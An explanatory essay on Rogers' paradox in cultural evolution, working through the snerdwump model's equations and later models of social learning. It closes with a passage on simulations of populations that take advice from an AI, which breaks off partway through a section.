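# Rogers' Paradox and AI Advice: Does Widespread Deference Erode Human Knowledge and Judgment?

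## Rogers' paradox: why cheap copying need not make a population better off

Rogers' paradox is a result in the theory of cultural evolution, which studies how knowledge and habits pass from person to person. The anthropologist Alan Rogers set it out in *Does Biology Constrain Culture?* (1988). People and other animals can find out what works by trying things for themselves, which takes time and carries risk, or they can copy somebody who seems to know, which is quicker and safer. Rogers showed with a few lines of algebra that copying can spread because of these advantages until most of the population relies on it, yet leave the average individual exactly as well off as before anyone copied. The result is a paradox because one would expect a population that can copy to do better than one that cannot.

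The same question now arises about advice from AI. Someone who adopts a chatbot's answer about a tax rule or a drug dose is copying, with almost no effort and without investigating the question. If most people do this most of the time, it could affect how well off they are, how many of them hold correct beliefs, and how many can still judge for themselves. One of these can improve while another gets worse, and much of the confusion about Rogers' result comes from treating them as the same thing.

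Individual learning is finding something out for oneself from the world, which requires time, effort or risk. Social learning, or copying, is adopting what another person or a machine does or says, which usually requires little of any of these. A person's payoff is the benefit of acting correctly minus the time, effort or risk of learning how; biologists use fitness instead. Population knowledge is the share of people whose belief or behaviour is currently correct. A population is at equilibrium when nobody would gain by switching between individual learning and copying.

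### An imaginary species in a changing world

Rogers wrote during a debate about sociobiology, the attempt to explain social behaviour by natural selection. One side argued that evolution would have removed the capacity for culture if culture had made its bearers less fit, so culture must benefit them on the whole. Critics replied that biology constrains culture too weakly to matter. Rogers noticed that both sides presented their claims as general truths, which a single counterexample could refute. So he invented a test case, the snerdwump, a creature with a very simple form of culture.

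Snerdwumps live in a world with two possible states, 0 and 1, and have two possible behaviours, also 0 and 1. A snerdwump receives w + b if its behaviour matches the state of the world and w − b if it does not, a difference of 2b. The baseline w does not depend on learning. In each generation, a disturbance occurs with probability u, after which both states are equally likely. Half of all disturbances therefore leave the state unchanged, so the chance of a change is u/2. For the same reason, a snerdwump with completely outdated information is still right half the time, by luck.

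Some snerdwumps are individual learners. They investigate, they always find the correct behaviour, and they pay bc for it, where c is the cost of learning as a fraction of b. Their payoff is

w + b(1 − c)

whatever anybody else does. On a graph with the share of copiers along the bottom, this is a flat line.

The rest each copy a randomly chosen member of the previous generation. Rogers compared the two methods to the eating habits of rats. A rat that samples unfamiliar food will sometimes poison itself but can widen its diet, while a rat that eats only what its elders ate runs less risk but discovers no new foods.

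### How copied information goes stale

A copier's payoff depends on how old the copied information is. Let p be the share of the population that copies. The copier has probability 1 − p of copying a learner, who observed the environment directly, in which case the information is one generation old. Otherwise the copier has copied another copier, who took the behaviour from someone a generation earlier, and the chain continues back until it reaches a learner. The information is therefore two generations old with probability p(1 − p), three generations old with probability p²(1 − p), and so on. Its average age is 1/(1 − p) generations, which is two when half the population copies and twenty when 95% does.

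Information one generation old has escaped disturbance with probability 1 − u, information two generations old with probability (1 − u)². If it has escaped, it is worth b to the copier. If it has not, the copier gains b or loses b with equal chance, which averages to nothing. Multiplying the chance of each age by the chance that information of that age still holds, and adding up, gives the copier's expected benefit:

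b × [(1 − p)(1 − u) + p(1 − p)(1 − u)² + p²(1 − p)(1 − u)³ + …]

Each term is the one before it times p(1 − u). A series of this kind is geometric, and its sum is the first term divided by one minus the multiplier. Rogers also allowed for a cost of copying, s, which shrinks the benefit by the factor 1 − s. The copier's payoff is then

w + b(1 − s)(1 − p)(1 − u) / [1 − p(1 − u)].

When copiers are very rare, their payoff is w + b(1 − s)(1 − u). A copier uses what the previous generation learned, and does better than a learner if the world changes slowly and copying takes little effort. When everybody copies, the payoff is just w, because nobody is tracking changes in the world and the inherited behaviour is no better than a random guess. The copiers' payoff falls steadily as they become more common. Rogers pointed out that the conclusion doesn't depend on the curve's exact shape or on who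 copies whom, as long as the curve falls steadily from above the learners' flat line to below it.

Where copiers earn more than learners, copying spreads, and where they earn less, it retreats, so the population settles where the curve meets the line. Setting the two payoffs equal and cancelling w and b leaves

(1 − s)(1 − p)(1 − u) = (1 − c)[1 − p(1 − u)].

The bracket on the right equals (1 − p)(1 − u) + u. Substituting that and collecting terms gives (1 − p)(1 − u)(c − s) = (1 − c)u, and hence the equilibrium share of copiers:

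p = 1 − (1 − c)u / [(1 − u)(c − s)].

Copying is more common when learning costs more, when copying costs less, and when the world changes more slowly. The formula gives a share of copiers between zero and one if (1 − u)(1 − s) is greater than 1 − c; otherwise, copying never spreads.

At this point a copier gets the same as a learner, who always gets w + b(1 − c). The population's average is therefore also w + b(1 − c), the same as it would be if nobody copied.

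Later writers called this a paradox because it conflicts with what we know of human history. Boyd, Richerson and Henrich (2011), in *The cultural niche*, recall the Franklin expedition, whose two well-supplied ships became trapped in the ice at King William Island in the Canadian Arctic in 1846. Every man died. The Netsilik Inuit have lived on that island for almost a thousand years, using caribou-skin clothing, snow houses, seal-fat lamps and harpoons that no single person could have worked out alone. Roald Amundsen, who spent two winters there from 1903, learned from the Netsilik how to dress and hunt, and his crew survived. Copying kept people alive there, so a model in which it brings no benefit is incomplete.

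The result is logically sound, though. In *When does selection favor learning from the old?*, Deffner and McElreath (2022) note that it is paradoxical only in that it conflicts with researchers' intuitions. They rebuilt the model with overlapping generations and again found that the fitness of individual learners determines the fitness of the population.

### Why equal payoffs mean less knowledge

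Payoff is the value of being right minus the cost of finding out. At equilibrium, learners and copiers have the same payoff. Copiers have a lower cost, so they must be right less often. This argument needs no geometric series, and it holds even if the world has more than two states or learners make mistakes. Whenever the two types coexist with equal payoffs and gain equally from being right, the method with the lower cost is less accurate.

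Rogers worked out by how much in an appendix. Call the chance that a copier is right x. A copier then earns w + (1 − s)b(2x − 1), because being right adds (1 − s)b and being wrong takes the same amount away. At equilibrium this must equal the learner's w + b(1 − c). Solving for the copier's chance of error gives

1 − x = (c − s) / [2(1 − s)].

If copying is free, the copiers' error rate is c/2. Each mistake loses a copier 2b, so copiers lose bc on average, exactly as much as learners lose by investigating. The error rate depends on the cost of learning but not on the rate of change u, which determines how many copy.

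Learners make no mistakes, so the share of the whole population in error is p times the copiers' error rate. Putting in the equilibrium value of p gives Rogers' expression for population knowledge:

share correct = 1 − [(c − s)(1 − u) − (1 − c)u] / [2(1 − s)(1 − u)].

In a population of learners the share correct is 1. Whenever copying has a foothold it is lower.

Suppose that w = b = 1, the learning cost c is 0.3, copying has no cost (s = 0), and a disturbance occurs in one generation out of twenty (u = 0.05). The equilibrium share of copiers is then 1 − 0.035/0.285, or 0.877.

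| Share who copy (p) | Payoff to a learner | Payoff to a copier | Mean payoff | Share who are correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.70 | 1.95 (for the first copier) | 1.70 | 1.00 |
| 0.50 | 1.70 | 1.90 | 1.80 | 0.98 |
| 0.877 (equilibrium) | 1.70 | 1.70 | 1.70 | 0.87 |
| 0.95 | 1.70 | 1.49 | 1.50 | 0.76 |
| 1 | 1.70 (for a lone learner) | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.50 |

Some copying is good for this population. When half of it copies, the average payoff is 1.80 instead of 1.70, and only about 2% are wrong. The average peaks at about 1.81, when 62% copy. *Does Culture Evolve?*, a set of Stanford course notes, includes the few lines of code needed to plot this rise and fall for Rogers' own parameter values.

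When 62% of the population copies, a copier still does better than a learner, so learners keep switching to copying. Each one who switches avoids the effort of learning but leaves others with one fewer fresh observation to draw on. Kameda and Nakanishi, in *Does Social/Cultural Learning Increase Human Adaptability?*, describe shared knowledge as something like a public good. Whoever adds to it does all the work and everybody benefits, so free-riders increase until free-riding has no advantage over learning, and by then the population has lost what it gained from copying.

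At equilibrium, the gain from less learning exactly offsets the loss from more errors, so mean payoff is the same as when everyone learns. Learning lowers mean payoff by 0.30 when everyone learns, but by only 0.037 when 88% copy, a gain of 0.263. However, 13% of the population is now wrong, and each of them is worse off by 2, which lowers mean payoff by the same 0.263. Population knowledge has fallen from 100% to 87%, and the share who have investigated anything for themselves has fallen from 100% to 12%.

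Even the 87% figure overstates how well informed the copiers are. Only 74% of the population has information that dates from after the last disturbance. The other 26% are guessing without knowing it, and half of them are right because the world has only two states. *Rogers' Paradox*, a textbook chapter that rebuilds the model in code, replaces the two states with an unlimited supply of new ones so that outdated behaviour is always wrong.

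Copying beyond the equilibrium makes the population worse off. When 95% copy, the mean payoff is 1.50, well below what the population would earn with no copying, and a quarter of its members are wrong. Snerdwumps would not stay at that level, because any copier could do better by learning. People might stay there if they overrated the source they copied from or had lost the ability to investigate.

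### What the retellings leave out

Most accounts consider only the payoffs. *The evolution of social learning*, an online tutorial that simulates the model, concludes that "Culture makes no difference." Its program records how many agents copy and what each type earns, but not how many are correct, which can be calculated from the settings. Learners in the tutorial find the right behaviour half the time, gain 1 when they do, and lose 0.2 on every attempt, so they average 0.3 above the baseline. Copiers lose nothing by copying and must average the same, so they are right about 30% of the time. With around four in five agents copying, culture lowers the share of the population that is correct from half to roughly a third, even though the average payoff is unchanged.

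Other retellings get the mechanism slightly wrong. According to *Group Coordination Catalyzes Individual and Cultural Intelligence*, mixed groups of learners and imitators "performed no better" than groups of learners because imitation amplifies noisy responses. That happens in some settings, but the learners in Rogers' model make no errors. His copiers go wrong only because the environment has changed since the behavior they copy was learned first-hand.

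Collins, Bhatt and Sucholutsky (2025), in *Revisiting Rogers' Paradox in the Context of Human-AI Interaction*, treat a population's average fitness as the quality of its collective understanding of the world. This is reasonable in their own simulations, where the cost of learning lowers the chance of success, so that a 5% cost reduces a learner's chance from 66% to 62.7%. Equal payoffs then mean that equally many individuals are right. In Rogers' model, the cost of learning is separate from the chance of success, so a reader who equates fitness with understanding there will conclude that knowledge held steady when it fell.

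Rogers himself was less interested in payoffs than his reputation suggests. He singled out as the model's main result a formula for r, the correlation between what snerdwumps do and what the world requires:

r = (1 − c) / [(1 − u)(1 − s)].

The share correct is (1 + r)/2, so this result also describes the population's knowledge, and it is an odd one. Making copying easier lowers the share correct, and so does slower environmental change, because it attracts more copiers. If disturbances in the worked example struck in one generation out of five instead of one in twenty, only 42% would copy and 94% would be right. Rogers offered hunter-gatherers as a possible illustration but warned readers to treat it sceptically. The foods available to the Aché of Paraguay may change too fast for tradition to be much use, so foragers look for themselves and choose well. Hunting techniques are hard to discover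 alone and slow to go out of date, so people copy them, and practice may drift a long way from the best available. In the model, heavy copying and accurate behaviour can coexist only under strict conditions. For nine in ten to copy while r stays at 0.9, learning has to be easy and the environment can change only once in 162 generations, or nearly 4,700 years for humans.

### Assumptions that carry the result

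Rogers assumed that the mix of learners and copiers changes slowly, over many generations, while information spreads fast. Franz and Nunn (2009), in *Rapid evolution of social learning*, dropped this assumption and simulated both processes together in runs of 200,000 generations. For many settings, mean payoff rose above the learners' level, by up to 120%, because the mix could adjust each time the world changed. Just after a change, copiers do badly and learners multiply. Once the learners have spread the new answer, copiers take over again and the population stops making investigations it does not need. The gain was largest when changes were rare, being right mattered a great deal and learning reduced a learner's payoff by a moderate amount. Outside those conditions, Rogers' equality remained a good approximation.

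A person can stop asking a chatbot at any time, whereas a snerdwump, the imaginary animal in Rogers' model, passes its way of learning on to its young. But being able to switch quickly helps only if people notice that the old answer has stopped working. In the simulation, selection works against outdated behaviour because copiers who have it leave fewer offspring. A person whose wrong answer has no visible consequences gets no signal that it is time to switch.

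Rogers closed with four things his model ignores that might explain why culture does seem to benefit humans. For example, people often imitate those who are doing well, but young snerdwumps are no more likely to copy successful snerdwumps than others. Snerdwumps also don't pick up useful behaviours more readily than useless ones.

Third, the model leaves out improvement. A snerdwump never modifies what it copies, so handed-down information can only lose value, whereas human techniques often improve as they are passed on. *Does Culture Evolve?* gives the example of nardoo, an Australian fern whose spore cases Aboriginal people process into flour. Unless it is processed correctly, nardoo destroys vitamin B1. Burke and Wills, who set out to cross Australia in 1860, ate it without knowing how to prepare it and seem to have died of the deficiency. The safe method had developed through many people's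 trials, more than a newcomer could repeat in one lifetime.

Finally, snerdwumps do not choose their method based on how good the available information is. The argument would only partly apply to a creature that copied first, checked the copy and investigated only if the copy failed, and later theorists modeled this strategy. Rogers did not claim to know which of the four omissions mattered most. Kameda and Nakanishi report that Robert Boyd and Peter Richerson examined the argument in 1995 and concluded that it is sound as long as the only benefit of copying is that it spares copiers the burden of learning for themselves.

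### Where an AI adviser differs from a fellow snerdwump

The most obvious difference is that asking a chatbot takes almost no effort, while finding a knowledgeable person and getting an answer from them takes some. Rogers' equations give a rough estimate of the effect. If copying reduces the copier's payoff by s = 0.2 and the other numbers in the worked example stay the same, 63% of people copy at equilibrium and 96% are right. If s = 0, 88% copy and 87% are right. The mean payoff is 1.70 in both cases. So once the mix of copiers and learners has settled, easier advice leaves the population less knowledgeable and no better off. Before then, people may be better off for a while, as the middle rows of the table suggest, and a survey taken during that period would find satisfied users and few errors.

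An AI system can also advise millions of people at once. The snerdwumps in Rogers' model copy one another at random, so usually some copiers have fresh answers while others have stale ones, and a correction can spread from whoever found it. People who all consult the same system have to wait for the same update. This does not by itself avoid the paradox, since Rogers' argument about payoffs applies to any pattern of copying in which the payoff to copying falls as copying becomes more common. But it does change how errors are distributed over time, because the same average error rate can mean that a few people are wrong at any given time or that nearly everybody is occasionally wrong at once.

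Collins and colleagues describe language models as social learners themselves, because their developers trained them on nearly everything that people have put on the web. A model's answer is at least as old as the text behind it, and each further period of delay multiplies the chance that it still holds by 1 − u. When people publish what the model told them, they add another step to the chain of copying that the geometric series describes, and the next model may train on what they published.

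Drawing on everyone's writing could still be better than asking one random person, since the most common answer is often better than a typical one. But outdated answers do not cancel out as independent errors do. Suppose that everyone who copies in the worked example adopts the most common answer of the previous period. When the world changes, the 12% who investigate find the new answer and the 88% who copy repeat the old one. The old answer then remains the most common until the world changes back. No real system follows so crude a rule, but the example shows that a larger pool of opinion is no protection if most of the pool is copied.

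Rogers' learners always find the truth, so no adviser could be more accurate than they are. Real people investigating a hard question often fail, and for them a good adviser may be more accurate as well as less effort. Some AI systems also do more than repeat what people have written. Collins and colleagues mention programs that learn by playing against themselves or by running code to see whether it works. In Rogers' terms, such a system is an individual learner whose learning takes no effort from the people it advises. The copiers' payoff falls as copying spreads only because fewer people are left to investigate the world, so it need not fall if a machine investigates accurately and often enough. Everyone could then copy, do better than any individual learner, and be right nearly all the time, although nobody would have checked any of it for themselves.

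## Later models in which copying does raise a population's knowledge

Later theorists changed Rogers' simplifying assumptions one at a time. In 1995 the anthropologist Robert Boyd and the ecologist Peter Richerson worked out that copying can improve how well people do on average only if it also makes individual learning easier or more accurate, because everyone at equilibrium does only as well as an individual learner. Kendal, Giraldeau and Laland (2009) recount in *The evolution of social learning rules* that Boyd and Richerson found two ways this can happen. People can switch between learning for themselves and copying, or they can improve on what they copy.

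Several later models also let individual learners fail, as Rogers' never did, which leaves room for knowledge to rise along with payoffs.

### Learning only when it is easy

A doctor may find one patient's rash easy to diagnose and the next patient's hard. Someone who can tell easy cases from hard ones can investigate the easy ones and copy others on the rest.

Suppose that being right is worth 1, being wrong is worth 0, and in one generation out of twenty the world changes in a way that makes all earlier behaviour wrong. Investigating is easy half the time, when it subtracts 0.05 from a person's payoff, and hard the other half, when it subtracts 0.55. People who always investigate lose 0.30 on average and end up with 0.70. If everybody investigates only when it is easy and copies otherwise, half the population still gathers fresh information every generation, about 95% are right, and the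 mean payoff is 0.93. Nobody would gain by changing strategy, because copying yields about 0.90, which is less than an easy investigation yields (0.95) but more than a hard one (0.45).

The population gains because people investigate only when it is easy for them. But they have to recognise an easy question before they start work on it, because a person who assumes every question is hard will always copy.

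### Copying first and checking the copy

Enquist, Eriksson and Ghirlanda (2007), in *Critical social learning*, proposed a strategy that needs no such foresight. A critical social learner copies first, checks whether the copied behaviour works, and investigates only if it does not. The strategy fails only if both methods fail. If copying succeeds with probability a and individual learning with probability d, the chance of ending up right is

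1 − (1 − a)(1 − d).

With a = 0.8 and d = 0.5, this comes to 0.9, better than either method alone, and the critical learner has to investigate only one time in five.

The value of a rises with the share of the previous generation that was right. Suppose that individual learning works half the time. The first generation after a change has nothing useful to copy, so only half of it finds the answer. In the next generation, half copy successfully and half of the rest find the answer themselves, which makes 75%. The generation after that reaches 87.5%. With an average of one change every twenty generations, the long-run average is 95%. For a skill that only one person in ten can discover alone, it is 69%. In both cases copying raises the population's knowledge far above the 50% or 10% that individual learning alone would produce.

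Enquist and colleagues found that critical learning always does better than pure copying and usually better than pure individual learning. It also resists invasion by other strategies unless copying is very inaccurate, the environment changes very often, or copying reduces fitness much more than individual learning does.

The ability to copy can be harder to establish than to maintain. Boyd and Richerson (1996), in *Why Culture is Common, but Cultural Evolution is Rare*, analysed a similar strategy in which this ability lowers fitness by a fixed amount, for example by requiring a larger brain. For the skill that one in ten can discover, if each copier observes one person and learning has no other drawbacks, the ability to copy is worth about 0.09 to the first individual who has it, because hardly anyone nearby has the skill. Once everybody copies, it is worth 0.59. If the ability lowered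 fitness by 0.3, it would therefore survive in a population that already had it but die out in one that did not. Boyd and Richerson suggest this is one reason so few species build on what earlier generations learned.

### What happens when checking has a cost

*Rogers' Paradox Recast and Resolved* (Rendell, Fogarty and Laland, 2009) states that critical learning assumes individuals can know that a behaviour is wrong without knowing which behaviour would be right. This is reasonable for a snare that catches nothing, but much less reasonable for a remedy for an illness that usually clears up by itself, since people may recover even if the remedy doesn't work. Similarly, someone who asks a chatbot for a program can see that it crashes, but would find it harder to tell that a summary of a long legal dispute is wrong.

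In Franz and Nunn's simulations, checking reduced the payoff by a tenth of the benefit of being right. Their payoff equations also give the outcome when the mix of strategies changes slowly, as Rogers assumed. This example assumes that individual learning always succeeds but reduces the payoff by 0.3, and that the world changes one generation in twenty.

| Cost of checking | Who remains at equilibrium | Share who copy without checking | Mean payoff | Share who are correct |
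|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | Critical learners only | 0% | 0.99 | 100% |
| 0.10 | Critical learners and copiers | 68% | 0.86 | 90% |
| 0.20 | Critical learners and copiers | 87% | 0.71 | 75% |
| Above 0.21 | Individual learners and copiers | 88% | 0.70 | 74% |

When everybody checks, nearly all behaviour is correct, and a copier who skips the check is wrong only in the one generation out of twenty when the world changes. Skipping the check becomes the better strategy once the penalty for checking exceeds 0.035. Copiers then free-ride on the checkers as they did on Rogers' learners. The population remains better off than it would be without copying until the penalty reaches 0.21, when critical learners disappear and Rogers' result returns. Critical learning therefore fully avoids the paradox only where the penalty for checking is very small compared with that for finding the answer.

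A conditional social learner reverses this order, investigating first and copying only if that fails. If the two methods fail independently, either order gives the same chance of ending up right, but the conditional learner has to investigate every time. In Rendell and colleagues' simulations, critical learning typically took over when individual learning reduced fitness by around ten times as much as copying did. Conditional learning did better where conditions varied from place to place, because a neighbour's behaviour was often wrong for the copier's location. Conditional learning also keeps everybody practised at investigating, a benefit that none of these models includes.

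### When neighbours compete

In Rogers' model, copiers can copy anyone. Rendell and colleagues instead placed 6,400 simulated individuals on a grid, each with eight neighbours, to test whether location matters. When copying and offspring could reach any part of the grid, Rogers' result more or less held. But when individuals copied only their neighbours and their offspring replaced only neighbours, copiers could take over almost the whole grid and leave the population worse off than if nobody had copied.

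Copiers next to an individual learner get fresh information without giving up any payoff to get it, so they out-reproduce the learner and the border moves forward. Copiers behind the border are surrounded by other copiers, and they have out-of-date information and very low payoffs. Learners can't re-establish themselves there, because any learner that appears by mutation immediately makes the copiers around it more successful than itself. In a version of the model where survival depended on payoff, the population shrank and sometimes died out.

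Rendell and colleagues suggest that copying from a select few people could have the same effect as copying from neighbours, but their own tests give this little support. When copying was local but offspring could settle anywhere, the outcome was the same as with no spatial structure. The harm came from local replacement, and it is not obvious what corresponds to that among people who choose advisers.

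Spatial structure sometimes allowed pure copying to raise the mean payoff above the learners' level. This happened when there were only ten possible states of the world, nearly correct behaviour still earned some payoff, and learning carried a large penalty. The gain arose because young individuals started with their parents' behaviour, which had been good enough for the parents to reproduce. It vanished when the simulation gave the young random behaviour at birth. Critical and conditional learners usually kept pure copiers out altogether, but pure copying could still beat both when there were few possible states and investigation was unreliable and carried a large penalty.

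### The social learning strategies tournament

All of these models compare a few strategies that theorists thought of in advance. *Why Copy Others?* (Rendell et al., 2010) instead reports a competition, open to anyone, with a €10,000 prize. Entrants wrote rules for agents that could use 100 different behaviours, a few with high payoffs and most with low ones. Payoffs changed at random over time. In each round an agent could try out a behaviour new to it (Innovate), copy one that another agent was using (Observe), or use a behaviour it already knew (Exploit). Only Exploit earned a payoff. In Rogers' model copying takes less effort than learning alone, but here each took up a round, and copying also introduced errors.

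Of the 104 entries, the ones that copied most did best. The winner, *discountmachine*, by Daniel Cownden and Timothy Lillicrap, used Observe for at least 95% of its learning. A version that could only innovate came last in the final round. Copying won even though 53% of Observe moves in the first phase taught the agent nothing, mostly because the agent already knew the behaviour it saw. An agent that innovates gets a random behaviour, whereas one that copies sees a behaviour that another agent has selected as the best it knows. When the organisers removed this selection, copying did poorly.

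The best strategies also kept their information fresh. They learned little while things went well and copied in bursts when payoffs fell, which usually meant that the environment had changed. *Discountmachine* also discounted what it knew according to age. If it had learned i rounds ago that a behaviour paid w, and it estimated that payoffs changed with probability p per round, it expected

w(1 − p)^i + m[1 − (1 − p)^i],

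where m is the average payoff of all behaviours. With p = 0.05 and m = 5, a behaviour that paid 20 ten rounds ago has an expected payoff of about 14, and after forty rounds about 7. Rogers' copiers could not do this, because they never know how old their information is. To use the winning strategy, a copier needs to know the date of a piece of information and roughly how fast its subject changes.

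Among the ten finalists, strategies that copied more had slightly higher average payoffs, while among poor strategies, those that copied more had much lower ones. But the better a finalist did in competition, the lower the average payoff tended to be in a population that used only that strategy. Strategies that almost never innovated depended on the discoveries of more innovative strategies and could drive them out. This result fits a general rule suggested by Kendal and colleagues, that the copying strategy that wins in the end is the one that can survive with the fewest individual learners around.

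Rendell, Boyd and colleagues (2011) returned to the tournament in *How copying affects the amount, evenness and persistence of cultural knowledge* and counted how many of the 100 behaviours at least one agent knew. This count differs from population knowledge, which is the share of people who are right. When more than about 70% of learning was copying, populations generally knew every behaviour, and some knowledge outlasted its discoverers by hundreds of generations. Most agents were using just one or two behaviours at any time, but the population still knew the others when payoffs changed.

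To maintain its stock of knowledge, the population needed at least a few new ideas. Many of these came from copying errors, which gave an agent a random behaviour that was occasionally a good one. When agents only copied and never made errors, the amount of knowledge fell almost to zero.

### Copying the successful and copying the majority

Where results are visible, copying whoever is doing well, instead of someone at random, is a powerful way to filter out poor solutions. *Innovation and cumulative culture through tweaks and leaps in online programming contests* (2018) describes contests in which everyone could see the code and score of every entry. Half the entries were near-copies of the current leader, and in only 3.8% were at least half the lines new. The copier needs to see how well others are doing and work out which part of their behaviour explains it. A contest score shows within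 seconds how well a piece of code performs, but a successful investor may have been lucky.

Sometimes the filtering requires no ability. Deffner and McElreath found that if badly adapted individuals die sooner, more of the surviving adults have the right behaviour, so even copying adults at random can work well. In one set of simulations, individual learning succeeded half the time, but between environmental changes the population kept improving until everybody had the right behaviour. After a change it recovered slowly, because 98% of its members were copiers. Older individuals are better to copy than younger ones only if the survival advantage is large enough to outweigh the rate of change, so copying the young is better when the environment changes often.

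Following the majority can also remove errors. In the model that Kendal and colleagues analysed, each copier can look at three people and do what at least two of them do. If 94% of people are right, the majority of three is right 99% of the time. If 5% of behaviours then stop working each generation, the share of people who are right stays at 94%, even with no individual learners. If that share falls below about 56%, though, copying the majority corrects too few errors to offset the 5% loss, and knowledge disappears.

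This works only because change in their model affects a small part of the population at a time, so most people are still right. Kendal and colleagues note that if a change makes everyone's behaviour obsolete at once, copying can't continue without individual learners. The majority would then be wrong, and copying it would preserve the error.

To avoid Rogers' result, all these models need a source of new information and some way to remove bad copies. The copier, the people being copied, or natural selection may remove them. When the copier does it, as in critical learning, the copier must be able to tell good copies from bad, and the benefit of doing so must outweigh the effort.

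### Improvement, and how skills are lost

Boyd and Richerson's other way out of the paradox is for people to improve on what they copy. In their 1996 paper, they contrast two ways early humans might have passed on stone flaking. If the young only spend time near suitable stones because their elders do, each has to discover flaking from scratch, and any improvement is lost when its inventor dies. If they can learn the technique by watching, they start from the improved version. Culture can then produce things that nobody could have invented alone, and a copier may know more than any individual learner. This requires the copier to learn the method as well as the result, and to understand it well enough to change it.

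Learners also have to copy improvements accurately enough to preserve them. *The evolution of high-fidelity social learning* (2020) argues that cumulative culture probably depends far more on preserving information reliably than on refining it efficiently. In its model, accurate copying evolves when, among other things, individual learning is easy and plentiful.

The anthropologist Joseph Henrich used the same idea in 2004 to explain how a population can lose skills it once had. Rising seas cut Tasmania off from mainland Australia more than 10,000 years ago. Archaeologists have found that early Tasmanians made bone tools and ate fish, and that their descendants stopped doing both. Henrich supposed that everyone tries to copy the most skilled person alive. Most fall short, typically by an amount α, but results vary, with a spread β, and now and then a learner surpasses the model. In a population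 of N learners, average skill changes each generation by

−α + β(0.577 + ln N).

A larger population has more chances of producing someone exceptional for the next generation to copy. If α is seven times β, about 620 learners are enough to maintain the skill. For a skill that is harder to copy, with α nine times β, it takes about 4,550, somewhat more than the roughly 4,000 people Henrich assumed lived in Tasmania. Archaeologists dispute whether Tasmanians lost skills because their population was too small, since people may give up fishing for reasons other than forgetting how.

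The mechanism does not depend on the Tasmanian case. Unlike Rogers' copiers, Henrich's learners always identify the best person to copy, but they can still lose a difficult skill if too few of them practise it.

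## Simulations of populations that learn from an AI

In the models discussed so far, people learn from the world or from one another. Since 2025, several researchers have added an AI that both learns from people and advises them, to test whether Rogers' paradox still holds.

### A thousand learners and one AI

Collins and colleagues simulated 1,000 agents in a world where the correct behaviour changes with probability u = 0.01 at each step. An agent that tries to learn for itself succeeds 62.7% of the time. Agents with the correct behaviour survive to the next step with probability 0.93, and the rest with probability 0.85. New agents replace those that die and inherit a survivor's way of learning, with occasional mutations. Each simulation ran for 200,000 steps, and the researchers averaged the share of agents with the correct behaviour over the last 50,000.

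With individual learning alone, the share of the population that was right was about 0.58, which is the 62.7% who succeed multiplied by their 93% chance of survival. The share was the same when agents could also copy one another without lowering their chance of survival. Collins and colleagues then added an AI that anyone could consult, also without lowering their chance of survival. At the end of each step, the program set the AI's chance of being right to the share of the population that was right. The long-run share was still 0.58, even when the researchers made copying people more harmful to survival or less reliable so that the AI became the better source. They released the work as a preprint in January 2025 and published the final version in *Philosophical Transactions of the Royal Society A* in 2026.

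This kind of AI is right exactly as often as a randomly chosen person, so it gives agents a second way to get information that was already available to them.

The equations in the preprint don't fully explain why anyone goes on copying. In them, a copier's expected success is 0.99 × 0.93, or about 92%, of the population average, so copiers would always do worse than learners and selection would remove them. The simulation may behave differently because agents who are wrong die sooner, which makes the survivors better than average to copy. The share of correct agents comes to 0.58 either way. But if copying did die out, the AI would make no difference only because hardly anyone used it.

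### Why knowledge stays level in this simulation

Population knowledge falls in Rogers' model but not in Collins and colleagues' model, because they have the penalty for learning reduce the chance of success instead of subtracting it separately from fitness.

The result changes if every attempt to learn lowers fitness, whether or not it succeeds, as in the online tutorial *Model 18*. Suppose learners are right 66% of the time, being right adds 1 to fitness, and each attempt to learn subtracts 0.05. Learners then average 0.61 above the baseline. Copying subtracts nothing, so at equilibrium copiers are right 61% of the time, which gives them the same payoff as learners. If all old behaviour becomes wrong in one step out of a hundred, about 62% of the population must be right for copiers to reach that rate. Copying therefore lowers the share of the population that is right only from 66% to 62%,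 because each attempt to learn subtracts so little, and it leaves the mean payoff at 0.61.

The finding that a freely available AI leaves collective understanding unchanged therefore depends on how the researchers modelled the cost of learning. Most of the time and money people spend finding something out, such as an afternoon of reading or a specialist's fee, doesn't make them less likely to be right, so Rogers' version fits these cases better.

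### Avoiding the AI, overriding it and retraining it

Collins and colleagues next tried several ways to improve the outcome. They first made the AI unavailable whenever its expected accuracy was lower than what an agent could achieve alone. Agents relied on it much less, but the long-run share of correct agents did not change. The rule uses only the AI's average accuracy, which is no better than that of learners once the population has settled. A doctor who investigates easy cases and copies colleagues on hard ones gains because the cases differ in difficulty. In this simulation all questions are equally hard, so agents gain nothing by choosing which ones to ask the AI.

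More agents were right when they could override the AI after its answer failed, as critical social learners do. This held at every rate of change the researchers tested, though the gain was smaller when the world changed quickly. Their formula for this strategy implies that the long-run share of agents who are right is about 0.89 when u = 0.01 and 0.71 when u = 0.5. This is a best case because the simulated agents recognise every wrong answer and lose nothing by checking.

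The researchers also varied how often the AI updated, in a population that already checked its answers. Above a certain frequency, updating more often made little difference, so a developer could save the expense. Below that frequency, fewer agents were right, and the drop was larger when the world changed faster.

In all these runs, the AI learned only from the population. Another simulation let it sometimes investigate the world itself. When its investigations took few resources and usually succeeded, many more agents were right, whether or not they checked its answers. When its investigations took few resources but usually failed, the AI often replaced what it had learned from people with its own mistakes, and fewer agents were right unless they checked. Both cases probably exist today, since an AI system can run a program within seconds to see whether it works but cannot test a forecast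 about a patient's next ten years.

Finally, the researchers supposed that relying on the AI weakens an agent's own ability to learn. Each time an agent learned from the AI, its chance of learning successfully by itself fell by a tenth, so seven uses cut that chance by more than half. An agent that is always right lives for about 14 steps, long enough to lose over three-quarters of its ability. Although the population checked the AI's answers throughout, its long-run share of correct agents was lower than with checking and no skill loss. When an answer failed, fewer agents could find the right one themselves, and the AI then learned from a less knowledgeable population.

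When agents could also learn from people, at a higher cost but without losing skill, the population learned from the AI less over time and most agents remained right. The population also recovered if the AI was phased out after the damage had occurred. Agents in the simulation can't regain lost ability, so recovery has to come from new agents, who start with their full ability and replace the old ones within a few dozen steps. Replacing all the people who had lost a skill would take decades, although people can also retrain. The 10% loss is an assumption for exploring the mechanism, not an estimate from data on people.

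### Directing each person to the best adviser

*When Should We Orchestrate Multiple Agents?* (Bhatt, Kapoor and colleagues, 2025) simulated agents with three AIs to consult, whereas agents in the other simulations have only one. One AI reflected the agents who had copied in the previous step, another those who had learned individually, and the third everyone. A central program, the orchestrator, tracked the expected performance of every agent and every way of learning, and chose the best available option for each agent. Agents could copy only their nearest neighbours, and one of the three AIs was always unavailable.

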